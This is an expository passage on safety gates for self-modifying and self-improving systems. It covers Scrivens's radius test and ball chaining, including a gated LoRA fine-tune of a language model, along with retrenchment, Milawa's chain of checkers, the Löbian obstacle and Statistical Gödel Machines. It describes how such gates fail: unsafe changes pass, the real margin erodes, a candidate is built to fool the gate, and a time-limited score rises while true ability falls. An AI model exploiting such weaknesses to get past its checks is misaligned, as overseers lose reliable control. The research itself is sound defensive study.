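*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) reports an experiment in which m was 0.326 and K was 44.57, which gave a radius of 0.0073. The test accepted 500 small changes in a row, all of them safe. Each test took 0.01 milliseconds, while a full check took 410 milliseconds. The test compared every new version with the same verified controller, so the changes' effects did not add up as link tolerances do.

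To move beyond the radius, the system has to return to the full check. Scrivens calls this *ball chaining*:

1. Measure the current controller's margin, estimate K and calculate the radius, dividing it by 2.5 for safety.
2. Try changes that should improve performance, and accept those within the radius.
3. Take the accepted version with the best performance and run the full safety check on it.
4. If it passes, make it the new centre and start again.

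### Why Scrivens rejects learned classifiers

Scrivens proposes the radius test as an alternative to a classifier that has learned to recognise safe changes. If safe and unsafe changes partly look alike to a classifier, accepting more of the safe ones also means accepting more of the unsafe ones. Scrivens proves that

share of safe changes accepted ≤ A × (share of unsafe changes accepted)^β,

where A is a constant and β is below 1. Suppose A is 1 and β is 0.5. If the classifier accepts a share of 1/n⁴ of unsafe changes at step n, it can accept at most 1/n² of the safe ones. Those shares add up to less than 2 over any number of steps, so improvement practically stops. The proof covers risks that shrink like a power of n, but some risks that shrink more slowly escape it.

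None of the 18 classifiers that Scrivens tested combined limited risk with continued improvement. One had learned its training examples perfectly, but its false-acceptance rates added up to at least 52 over the test. The radius test, however, would accept fewer than one in a million random changes of the size that the classifiers faced, so the changes had to be about 30 times smaller.

### Three controllers over ten rounds

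Scrivens ran ball chaining on a robot that steers around three obstacles, on a simulated two-joint arm, and on the same arm with obstacles added. The table shows the margin at the start of each round for one run in each setup.

| Round | Robot | Arm | Arm with obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 2.88 | 0.046 |
| 1 | 0.287 | 3.84 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.244 | 3.74 | 0.041 |
| 3 | 0.186 | 3.69 | 0.029 |
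| 4 | 0.130 | 3.78 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 3.78 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 0.102 | 4.31 | 0.005 |
| 7 | 0.082 | 5.04 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 0.062 | 5.42 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.050 | 5.61 | 0.001 |

The robot's performance improved by about 10%, averaged over five runs, but in the run shown its margin fell by 86% as the better-performing versions passed closer to the obstacles. It was still safe on every listed journey, so the full checks gave no reason to stop.

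The arm counted as safe if its average reward was at least −20. The optimiser was increasing that same reward, so the arm's safety margin grew as its performance improved. With obstacles added, safety and reward were no longer the same thing. From round 5 on, the reward stayed at about −9.8 while the margin fell from 0.007 to 0.001.

One limit of the guarantee is that the full check for the robot covers only a sample of journeys, 100 in the main experiment. The robot could still hit an obstacle on a journey outside the sample, so passing the check does not count here as a certificate for the whole operating range.

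The constant K is also an estimate in these runs. If it were correct, the safety factor of 2.5 would limit the loss in any round to 40% of the remaining margin. But the arm with obstacles lost more than half in round 4, when its margin fell from 0.016 to 0.007, which suggests the estimate was too low. In one of five runs with this arm, the radius test accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. The full check can stop an unsafe version from becoming the next centre, but it can't stop that version from running before then.

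Scrivens also calculated K from the equations of controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, instead of estimating it from samples. This made the radius much smaller, by a factor of about 770 for the largest controller, so the system would need far more full checks to travel the same distance.

### Fine-tuning a language model

Scrivens then applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The experiment used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, here about 1.26 million. The full check was ten adversarial prompts, and the margin was the share the model handled safely.

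Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed within the current radius and needed no full check. The other 42 needed one, and each time the model passed and became the new centre. The full checks took about 21 minutes in total, compared with about 100 minutes if Scrivens had run one at every step. The weights moved 234 times as far as a single radius would have allowed.

With 50 prompts instead of ten, the model failed 20 of 49 full checks and ended the run with a score of 0.98, which counted as unsafe. Either an unsafe step had passed the radius test, or a change that failed the full check had stayed in the model. The radius test still accepted about three quarters of the steps, but this does not show that those steps were safe. Scrivens nevertheless concludes from the acceptance rate that the method works with any safety test.

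The share of prompts passed is also a poor fit for this method. It jumps whenever one answer changes from safe to unsafe, so, like a rounded output, it has no useful Lipschitz constant. In an experiment with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, Scrivens used a smoother measure, counting the model as safe if its perplexity stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes tested within the radius were safe, but so were 92 of the 100 tested outside it. The radius was much stricter than necessary, and it too depended on an estimated constant.

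### When the real margin shrinks

Returning to the original specification removes uncertainty that has built up in the proofs, but it doesn't stop an optimiser from using up the real margin, as the robot's ten rounds show.

The same could happen to the brake if the direct proofs only had to show that each controller was within 0.010 of f. If the optimiser tends to produce controllers that brake gently, S_5 might brake 0.004 less than f and S_10 0.008 less, with a correct direct proof for each. The engineers would know exactly how far S_10 was from f, but only 0.002 of its margin would be left for the sensor and the model of the car, which need 0.004.

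Requiring every directly verified controller to be within 0.001 of f prevents this, as long as f still describes what the brake should do. S_5 would fail, and the designer would have to correct it before the chain continued. Scrivens's robot had no such formula to return to, but its engineers could have set a minimum margin. If they had required the margin to stay at or above half of its original 0.357, the run would have stopped after three re-centrings, with about half of the total improvement.

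## Keeping the specification and the checker fixed while the system changes

Re-anchoring S_5 to f is useful only if f describes what S_5 is supposed to do and the program that checks the proof accepts only valid proofs. Both conditions become harder to meet as a chain grows, because successors gain inputs and abilities that f doesn't cover, and engineers want faster checkers for longer proofs.

### New inputs and new abilities

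Suppose S_5 has a camera that estimates the road's grip, g, which is 1 on dry asphalt and lower on a wet road. The formula f depends only on speed and distance, so it gives the same command whatever g is. If S_5 can also steer around an obstacle, a proof about its brake commands doesn't show that it steers correctly.

Strict refinement does not allow such additions. *Refinement and Verification of Real-Time Systems* (Kolano, Furia and colleagues, 2010) describes ASTRAL, a specification language in which engineers develop a system through increasingly detailed levels. In ASTRAL's original, sequential form of refinement, a lower level can add variables and types, but each of its actions must implement an action from the level above. For example, engineers could replace "brake" with "read the sensors, calculate, send the command", but they could not add "steer".

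A system can improve without gaining a new ability. Lu shows this with a program that repairs small logical formulas by changing their operators (AND, OR or XOR). For formulas with eight inputs and seven changeable operators, the program can produce 2,187 functions. Blind search took an average of 1,094 calls to the verifier. Using the counterexamples from failed attempts cut this to about 10, but the program could still produce exactly the same 2,187 functions. When it was allowed to change only the four lowest operators, it could produce 81, and Lu proved that some functions then can't be reached by any search. In the brake's chain, f still applies when the system gets better at searching for the same kind of controller, but a new permission, such as control of the steering, requires an addition to f.

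### Retrenchment

Some changes fit neither strict refinement nor a plain tolerance. Banach and Poppleton developed *retrenchment* for these cases. Refinement starts from a relation R between the states of the old and new systems, and requires every step to preserve it. Retrenchment weakens this with three extra clauses:

- The *within* clause, W, restricts the starting states and inputs that the claim covers.
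- The *output* clause, O, adds detail about the results when R still holds after the step.
- The *concedes* clause, C, describes what may happen instead when R no longer holds.

For every step of the new system that starts with R and W true, the old system must have a corresponding step after which

(R and O) or C

is true.

*Formalising the Continuous/Discrete Modeling Step* (Banach, Zhu and colleagues, 2011) applies this to a stopping train. In the continuous design, the braking force grows steadily until the train stops. A digital controller recalculates the force at intervals and holds it constant between them. If the train starts braking at speed V and stops after time T, a controller with N intervals stops it V × T/(6N) short of the intended point. At 20 metres per second, with 10 seconds to stop and 100 intervals, the train travels 133 metres and stops 0.33 metres short.

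This step doesn't preserve the relation "within 0.4 metres". If the digital train starts 0.4 metres behind the continuous one, it ends 0.73 metres behind. Banach and colleagues therefore use W to require that both trains start with the same position and speed, and O to bound the difference at the end, and they set C to false because they concede nothing.

Their bound comes from a general theorem about differential equations and grows exponentially with the stopping time. For the figures above, the bound is about 8.7 kilometres, although the real difference is 33 centimetres. Using more intervals shrinks the bound, but bringing it below one metre would take about 880,000 of them.

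### How concessions combine

For an example with real concessions, suppose the brake's S_1 uses a new distance sensor that can't read beyond 150 metres. Its designer concedes that at greater distances S_1 may give the command for 150 metres. S_2 then uses a speed sensor that reports 40 metres per second for anything above 35, and its designer concedes that above 35 S_2 may give the command that S_1 gives at 40. The table leaves out the usual small tolerances.

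| At 36 m/s with 200 m to go | Command | Difference from f |
|---|---|---|
| f | 0.405 | 0 |
| Distance concession only (S_1) | 0.540 | 0.135 |
| Speed concession only | 0.500 | 0.095 |
| Both concessions (S_2) | 0.667 | 0.262 |

Together the concessions change the command by more than the sum of their separate effects, because one enlarges the effect of the other. Somebody therefore has to work out what each combination of concessions allows, rather than adding them up as with link tolerances.

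Under the proof obligation, if two links hold, then at each step either both relations survive or a concession applies in the first link, the second, or both. With ten links there are up to 1,024 combinations, and only one has no concessions. The within clauses of all ten links must also hold. After a conceded step, R may be false, in which case the obligation doesn't cover the next step. The brake recovers once the car is within 150 metres and below 35 metres per second, because it calculates each command from fresh readings. A controller that remembers earlier values might not recover.

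A concession can also be so broad that it removes the guarantee. If C is "any command from 0 to 1", every controller passes. In *Refining interfaces*, Déharbe, Gomes and Moreira (2009) object that retrenchment permits behaviour that the original specification doesn't contain. They needed to run a counter designed for ordinary 32-bit integers on a smart card that has only shorter ones. They left the specification unchanged and translated between the two kinds of integer inside ordinary refinement, where existing tools can check the translation.

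That works when the translation loses nothing, but the brake's new sensors lose information. Banach and colleagues recommend retrenchment only for steps that refinement can't handle, with refinement before and after. They warn that using retrenchment alone makes it much harder to track which properties survive. Each concession needs its own entry in the error budget, with the inputs it affects and a separate argument that the conceded behaviour is safe.

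### Extending f or replacing it

A *conservative extension* adds to the specification without changing any answer it already gives. For the camera, the engineers could define

f'(v, d, g) = v²/(16dg), capped at 1.

On a dry road g is 1 and f' equals f, so every proof about dry roads remains valid. The engineers don't have to reopen old decisions, and a reviewer only has to examine the formula for wet roads, which no earlier proof supports.

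The translation between the old and new inputs can introduce its own error. If the camera reports a grip of 0.99 on a dry road, a command of 0.500 becomes 0.505. This uses half of the brake's margin, even if the controller matches f' exactly. Lu makes the related point that comparing two generations that encode their records differently requires an explicit translation.

The reason to revise f is that it may be wrong. Suppose the manufacturer fits harder tyres, and full braking now slows the car by 6 metres per second every second instead of 8. At 20 metres per second with 60 metres to go, f still gives 0.417, and the car takes 80 metres to stop. A conservative extension would preserve this mistake. The correct formula is now v²/(12d), which gives 0.556.

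The two formulas differ here by 0.139, about 14 times the margin, so a certificate against the old formula is no evidence that the controller is safe under the new one. The engineers have to derive a new margin and certify the current controller again, as they did with S_0.

They should also revise the specification openly, recording the old formula, the new one and the reason for the change. Otherwise a revision can hide drift. If S_9 brakes 0.009 harder than f, someone could make its behaviour the new specification, and the recorded deviation would fall to zero while the car braked exactly as before. Extending the specification is better when the old answers are still right, because it leaves less room to hide drift. When they are wrong, an extension only makes the error harder to remove.

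### Milawa's chain of checkers

The program that checks the proofs may also need successors, because checking every proof in the smallest possible steps is slow. But a more powerful checker is more complicated and more likely to contain a mistake.

Milawa is a theorem prover that solves this problem with a chain of checkers. The project's home page, *Milawa*, describes the first checker as short enough for people to verify by reading it. The first checker then verifies a proof that the second accepts only formulas that the first would accept. The second does the same for the third, and so on. The last program in the chain can search for proofs automatically, and the developers used it to find the proofs that the chain needed. It writes these proofs in a form that the first checker can verify, so the method isn't circular.

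*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes the stages. Level 2 adds rules for propositional logic, Level 3 basic functions, Level 10 conditional rewriting, and Level 11 the high-level tactics that people use. When the program starts, it replaces its checker with each level in turn, and the current checker must first approve its replacement.

Level 11 can accept in one step a theorem that would take Level 1 a very large number of steps. Moore writes in *Milawa*, the abstract of a talk on the system, that nobody has to write out the long proof. It is enough to know that the proof exists, and the trusted checker has verified the argument that it does.

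All of this depends on the first checker, which Davis and Myreen verified using HOL4, a different theorem prover. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that the 1,700-line kernel (the core that contains the first checker) follows this logic, and that the software running the kernel executes it correctly. That software consists of 8,200 lines of verified machine code and an unverified 200-line program that allocates memory. The guarantee still depends on the processor working as described and on HOL4 being correct.

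### Why the chain needs exactness

Each Milawa level accepts only what its predecessor accepts. This relation is transitive, like exact refinement, so no error accumulates between Level 1 and Level 11. Every later level is therefore tied to the base, a link that re-anchoring needs new proofs to establish for the brake. Exactness is also easier in Milawa's logic, which has no rounding because its only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on.

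A chain of checkers with numerical tolerances would accumulate error as the chain of controllers does. Suppose each new checker could accept a bound up to 0.0001 smaller than its predecessor would. After ten replacements, a controller that is 0.011 away from f could receive a certificate for 0.010. One drifting checker could also affect the certificates of every later controller at once, whereas a tolerance in one controller affects only that controller and its successors.

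Approximate controllers don't require an approximate checker, however. The statement

|S_5(x) − f(x)| ≤ 0.001

contains a tolerance, but it is either true or false. A 32-bit number is an exact fraction, and so is the brake's formula for any two such numbers, so a checker can settle each comparison with whole numbers. For functions such as the sine, it can use two fractions with the exact value between them. A checker that uses floating-point arithmetic for speed should allow for its own rounding, as Murray's certifier does, and always err towards rejection. It may then refuse some valid proofs, but it still accepts only what an exact checker would.

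Milawa's later levels are faster and easier to use, but they can't prove anything that Level 1 couldn't prove in principle. If a successor needs a new mathematical assumption, someone outside the chain has to decide whether to add it, much as the engineers have to decide whether to revise f.

### The Löbian obstacle

A more ambitious design would have no outside checker, and each system would judge for itself whether its successor's reasoning is sound. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies this problem using idealised agents that act only on proofs. An agent *tiles* if it approves building a similar agent with the same goals, which can in turn approve another.

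One reason to use proofs instead of tests is that the risk left by testing accumulates over successive modifications. If each self-modification has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophic failure, the chance of at least one such failure over 1,000 modifications is about 63%. Proofs avoid this separate risk at each step, provided that their axioms are true.

Suppose a parent reasons in a mathematical theory T, and its child takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. The parent can't examine every action in advance, because the child may be cleverer and face new situations. To approve the child, the parent needs the general principle that any action T proves safe is in fact safe.

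*Löb's theorem* prevents the parent from proving this principle. If a theory T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and proves "if T proves X, then X is true", the theorem implies that T also proves X. If T proved the principle for every statement, it would also prove false ones, such as 0 = 1. The parent therefore can't give general approval to a child that uses the same theory, even though the parent relies on that theory itself. This is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

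### A finite supply of trust

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T+1 be T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, let T+2 be T+1 plus the same assumption about T+1, and so on. A parent that reasons in T+2 can approve a child that reasons in T+1.

Each generation uses up one level. If S_0 starts with T+100, its first successor uses T+99, and the hundredth has only T, with no levels left. The engineers can't make the levels last longer by making each step smaller. Mathematicians also define infinite levels above the finite ones, but starting there doesn't help, because each successor has to use a particular lower level and every descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps. Later generations can also prove fewer theorems, even if they are better in other ways.

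Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found ways to avoid this descent. In one, each agent trusts its successor's theory only under a condition that holds for each generation but that the agent's own theory can't prove for all generations at once. In a standard version, the agent then wrongly believes that ordinary set theory contains a contradiction. Another method limits every claim of safety to k steps, where k is a number the agents don't know. When the child proves that an action is safe for k steps, the parent concludes that it is safe for k − 1. Someone outside the chain can see that k may be arbitrarily large. Neither method covers agents that reason with probabilities, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left as an open problem.

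*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives first results for such agents, which don't face the Löbian obstacle. In the paper, an agent tiles if it never strictly prefers to modify itself. One theorem covers an agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. If outcomes depend only on outward behaviour, this agent gains nothing by changing its code, because it could behave the same way without the change. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a later decision. Their theorem for an agent that decides step by step requires its decisions to be well coordinated already, an assumption they call bold and unjustifiable.

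A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows for an error when the agent predicts its own later choices. The error carries over to the final result without growing, so L is 1 for that step in the error budget.

The brake's engineers can avoid the Löbian obstacle by keeping a fixed checker outside the chain. The checker examines a proof about S_6 itself, so S_5 doesn't need to trust S_6's reasoning. The checker doesn't have to establish its own soundness either, because people can do that with tools such as HOL4. Milawa doesn't establish its own soundness either. Its Level 1 shows that every formula Level 2 accepts has a Level 1 proof, but the truth of Level 1's theorems has to be established outside Milawa.

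This arrangement suits a brake controller, which calculates commands but doesn't decide which proofs to accept. The obstacle returns if successors take over that decision.

### What no automatic gate can guarantee

Even a fixed checker has limits. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a *gate*, an automatic procedure that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed successor. They ask whether such a gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

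For programs in general, it can't. Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1, and scores 0 otherwise. The current program scores 0. A designer can then write a candidate that runs the gate on its own code and does the following:

- If the gate accepts the candidate, it outputs 0 and is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects the candidate, it outputs 1 and is a real improvement.

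The gate is wrong either way. Moser and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the gate only has to find one improvement among many proposals, or uses randomness and may be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to write a candidate that the gate misjudges, but such a candidate still exists.

A gate can guarantee that it never accepts a bad successor or that it never misses a good one, but it can guarantee both only if the problem is limited. A gate that requires a proof of improvement, for example, never accepts a bad successor but misses infinitely many good ones. If the number of proposals and the number of test steps for each are fixed, the gate can test every proposal. A candidate designed to trick the gate by running it inside itself then fails, because doing so would exceed the time limit. Moser and colleagues checked these main theorems in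 Lean.

The restored guarantees apply only to the score within the time limit, and that score can rise while the true score falls. For example, a program might solve all 20 of its tasks, but too slowly for any to count. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another, so the measured score rises and the gate accepts the update. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve at any speed has fallen from 20 to 10. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional evaluation with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss, much as a direct proof against f reveals drift that the links allow.

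The brake's existing limits make the question decidable. A command that arrives late counts as a failure, and the operating range contains about 5 × 10^16 pairs of 32-bit speeds and distances. A computer that tested a billion pairs a second would finish in roughly 19 months, though a proof is quicker. The engineers can also tolerate a gate that rejects some good controllers, as long as it never accepts a dangerous one.

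### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Such proofs are hard to obtain for systems that learn from data. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses statistical tests instead. A candidate replaces the current system only if fresh data show, at a required level of confidence, that it scores better on average.

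Some of these tests will be wrong, so the method has an error budget, δ, for the probability of ever accepting a change that is no improvement. The kth test may use at most α_k of it. One schedule is

α_k = δ/(k(k + 1)).

With a total error budget of δ = 5%, the first three tests get shares of 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their shares. If the scoring method stays the same throughout, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement.

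The guarantee requires a *protected verification layer*, which contains the evaluator, access to test data, the test code and the record of the error budget. The system can change its model or training method, but not this layer. A new evaluator or target needs a separate argument, and a certificate issued under the old rules can't authorise it. The engineers' rule for revising f serves the same purpose.

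Wu and colleagues tested the method on a program for numerical integration, with 2,000 simulated runs of 40 rounds. When eight quick comparisons were enough to adopt a change, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one that was no improvement. With the full method none did, and the share of problems solved at the end rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many comparisons. A simpler rule, which allowed each test a 5% error without an overall budget, also led to no false adoptions and needed slightly fewer comparisons. At a stricter accuracy requirement, there were no false adoptions even with the quick comparisons, so the extra tests had no benefit.

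They also ran two rounds on an image classifier. The first change raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points in the confirmation test, and the system adopted it. The second had looked 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on the confirmation data, so the system kept its existing model.

Unlike the brake's guarantee, this one protects an average score. "Scores higher than" is transitive, so a chain of correct decisions can't lead to a lower score on a fixed measure. But a controller that was slightly more accurate in most situations and braked far too gently in one rare situation could still pass. Wu and colleagues state that their result doesn't limit catastrophic losses of this kind, so the brake would still need a bound for every input.

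As with shrinking link tolerances, later successors face stricter requirements. In one of Wu and colleagues' calculations, a test with at most 512 observations detected a modest real improvement 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level allotted to the tenth test. They also prove that if the strength of evidence from any one test is capped, the system will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. Collecting more evidence for later tests can avoid this outcome. Restarting the budget without a new argument would void the guarantee.
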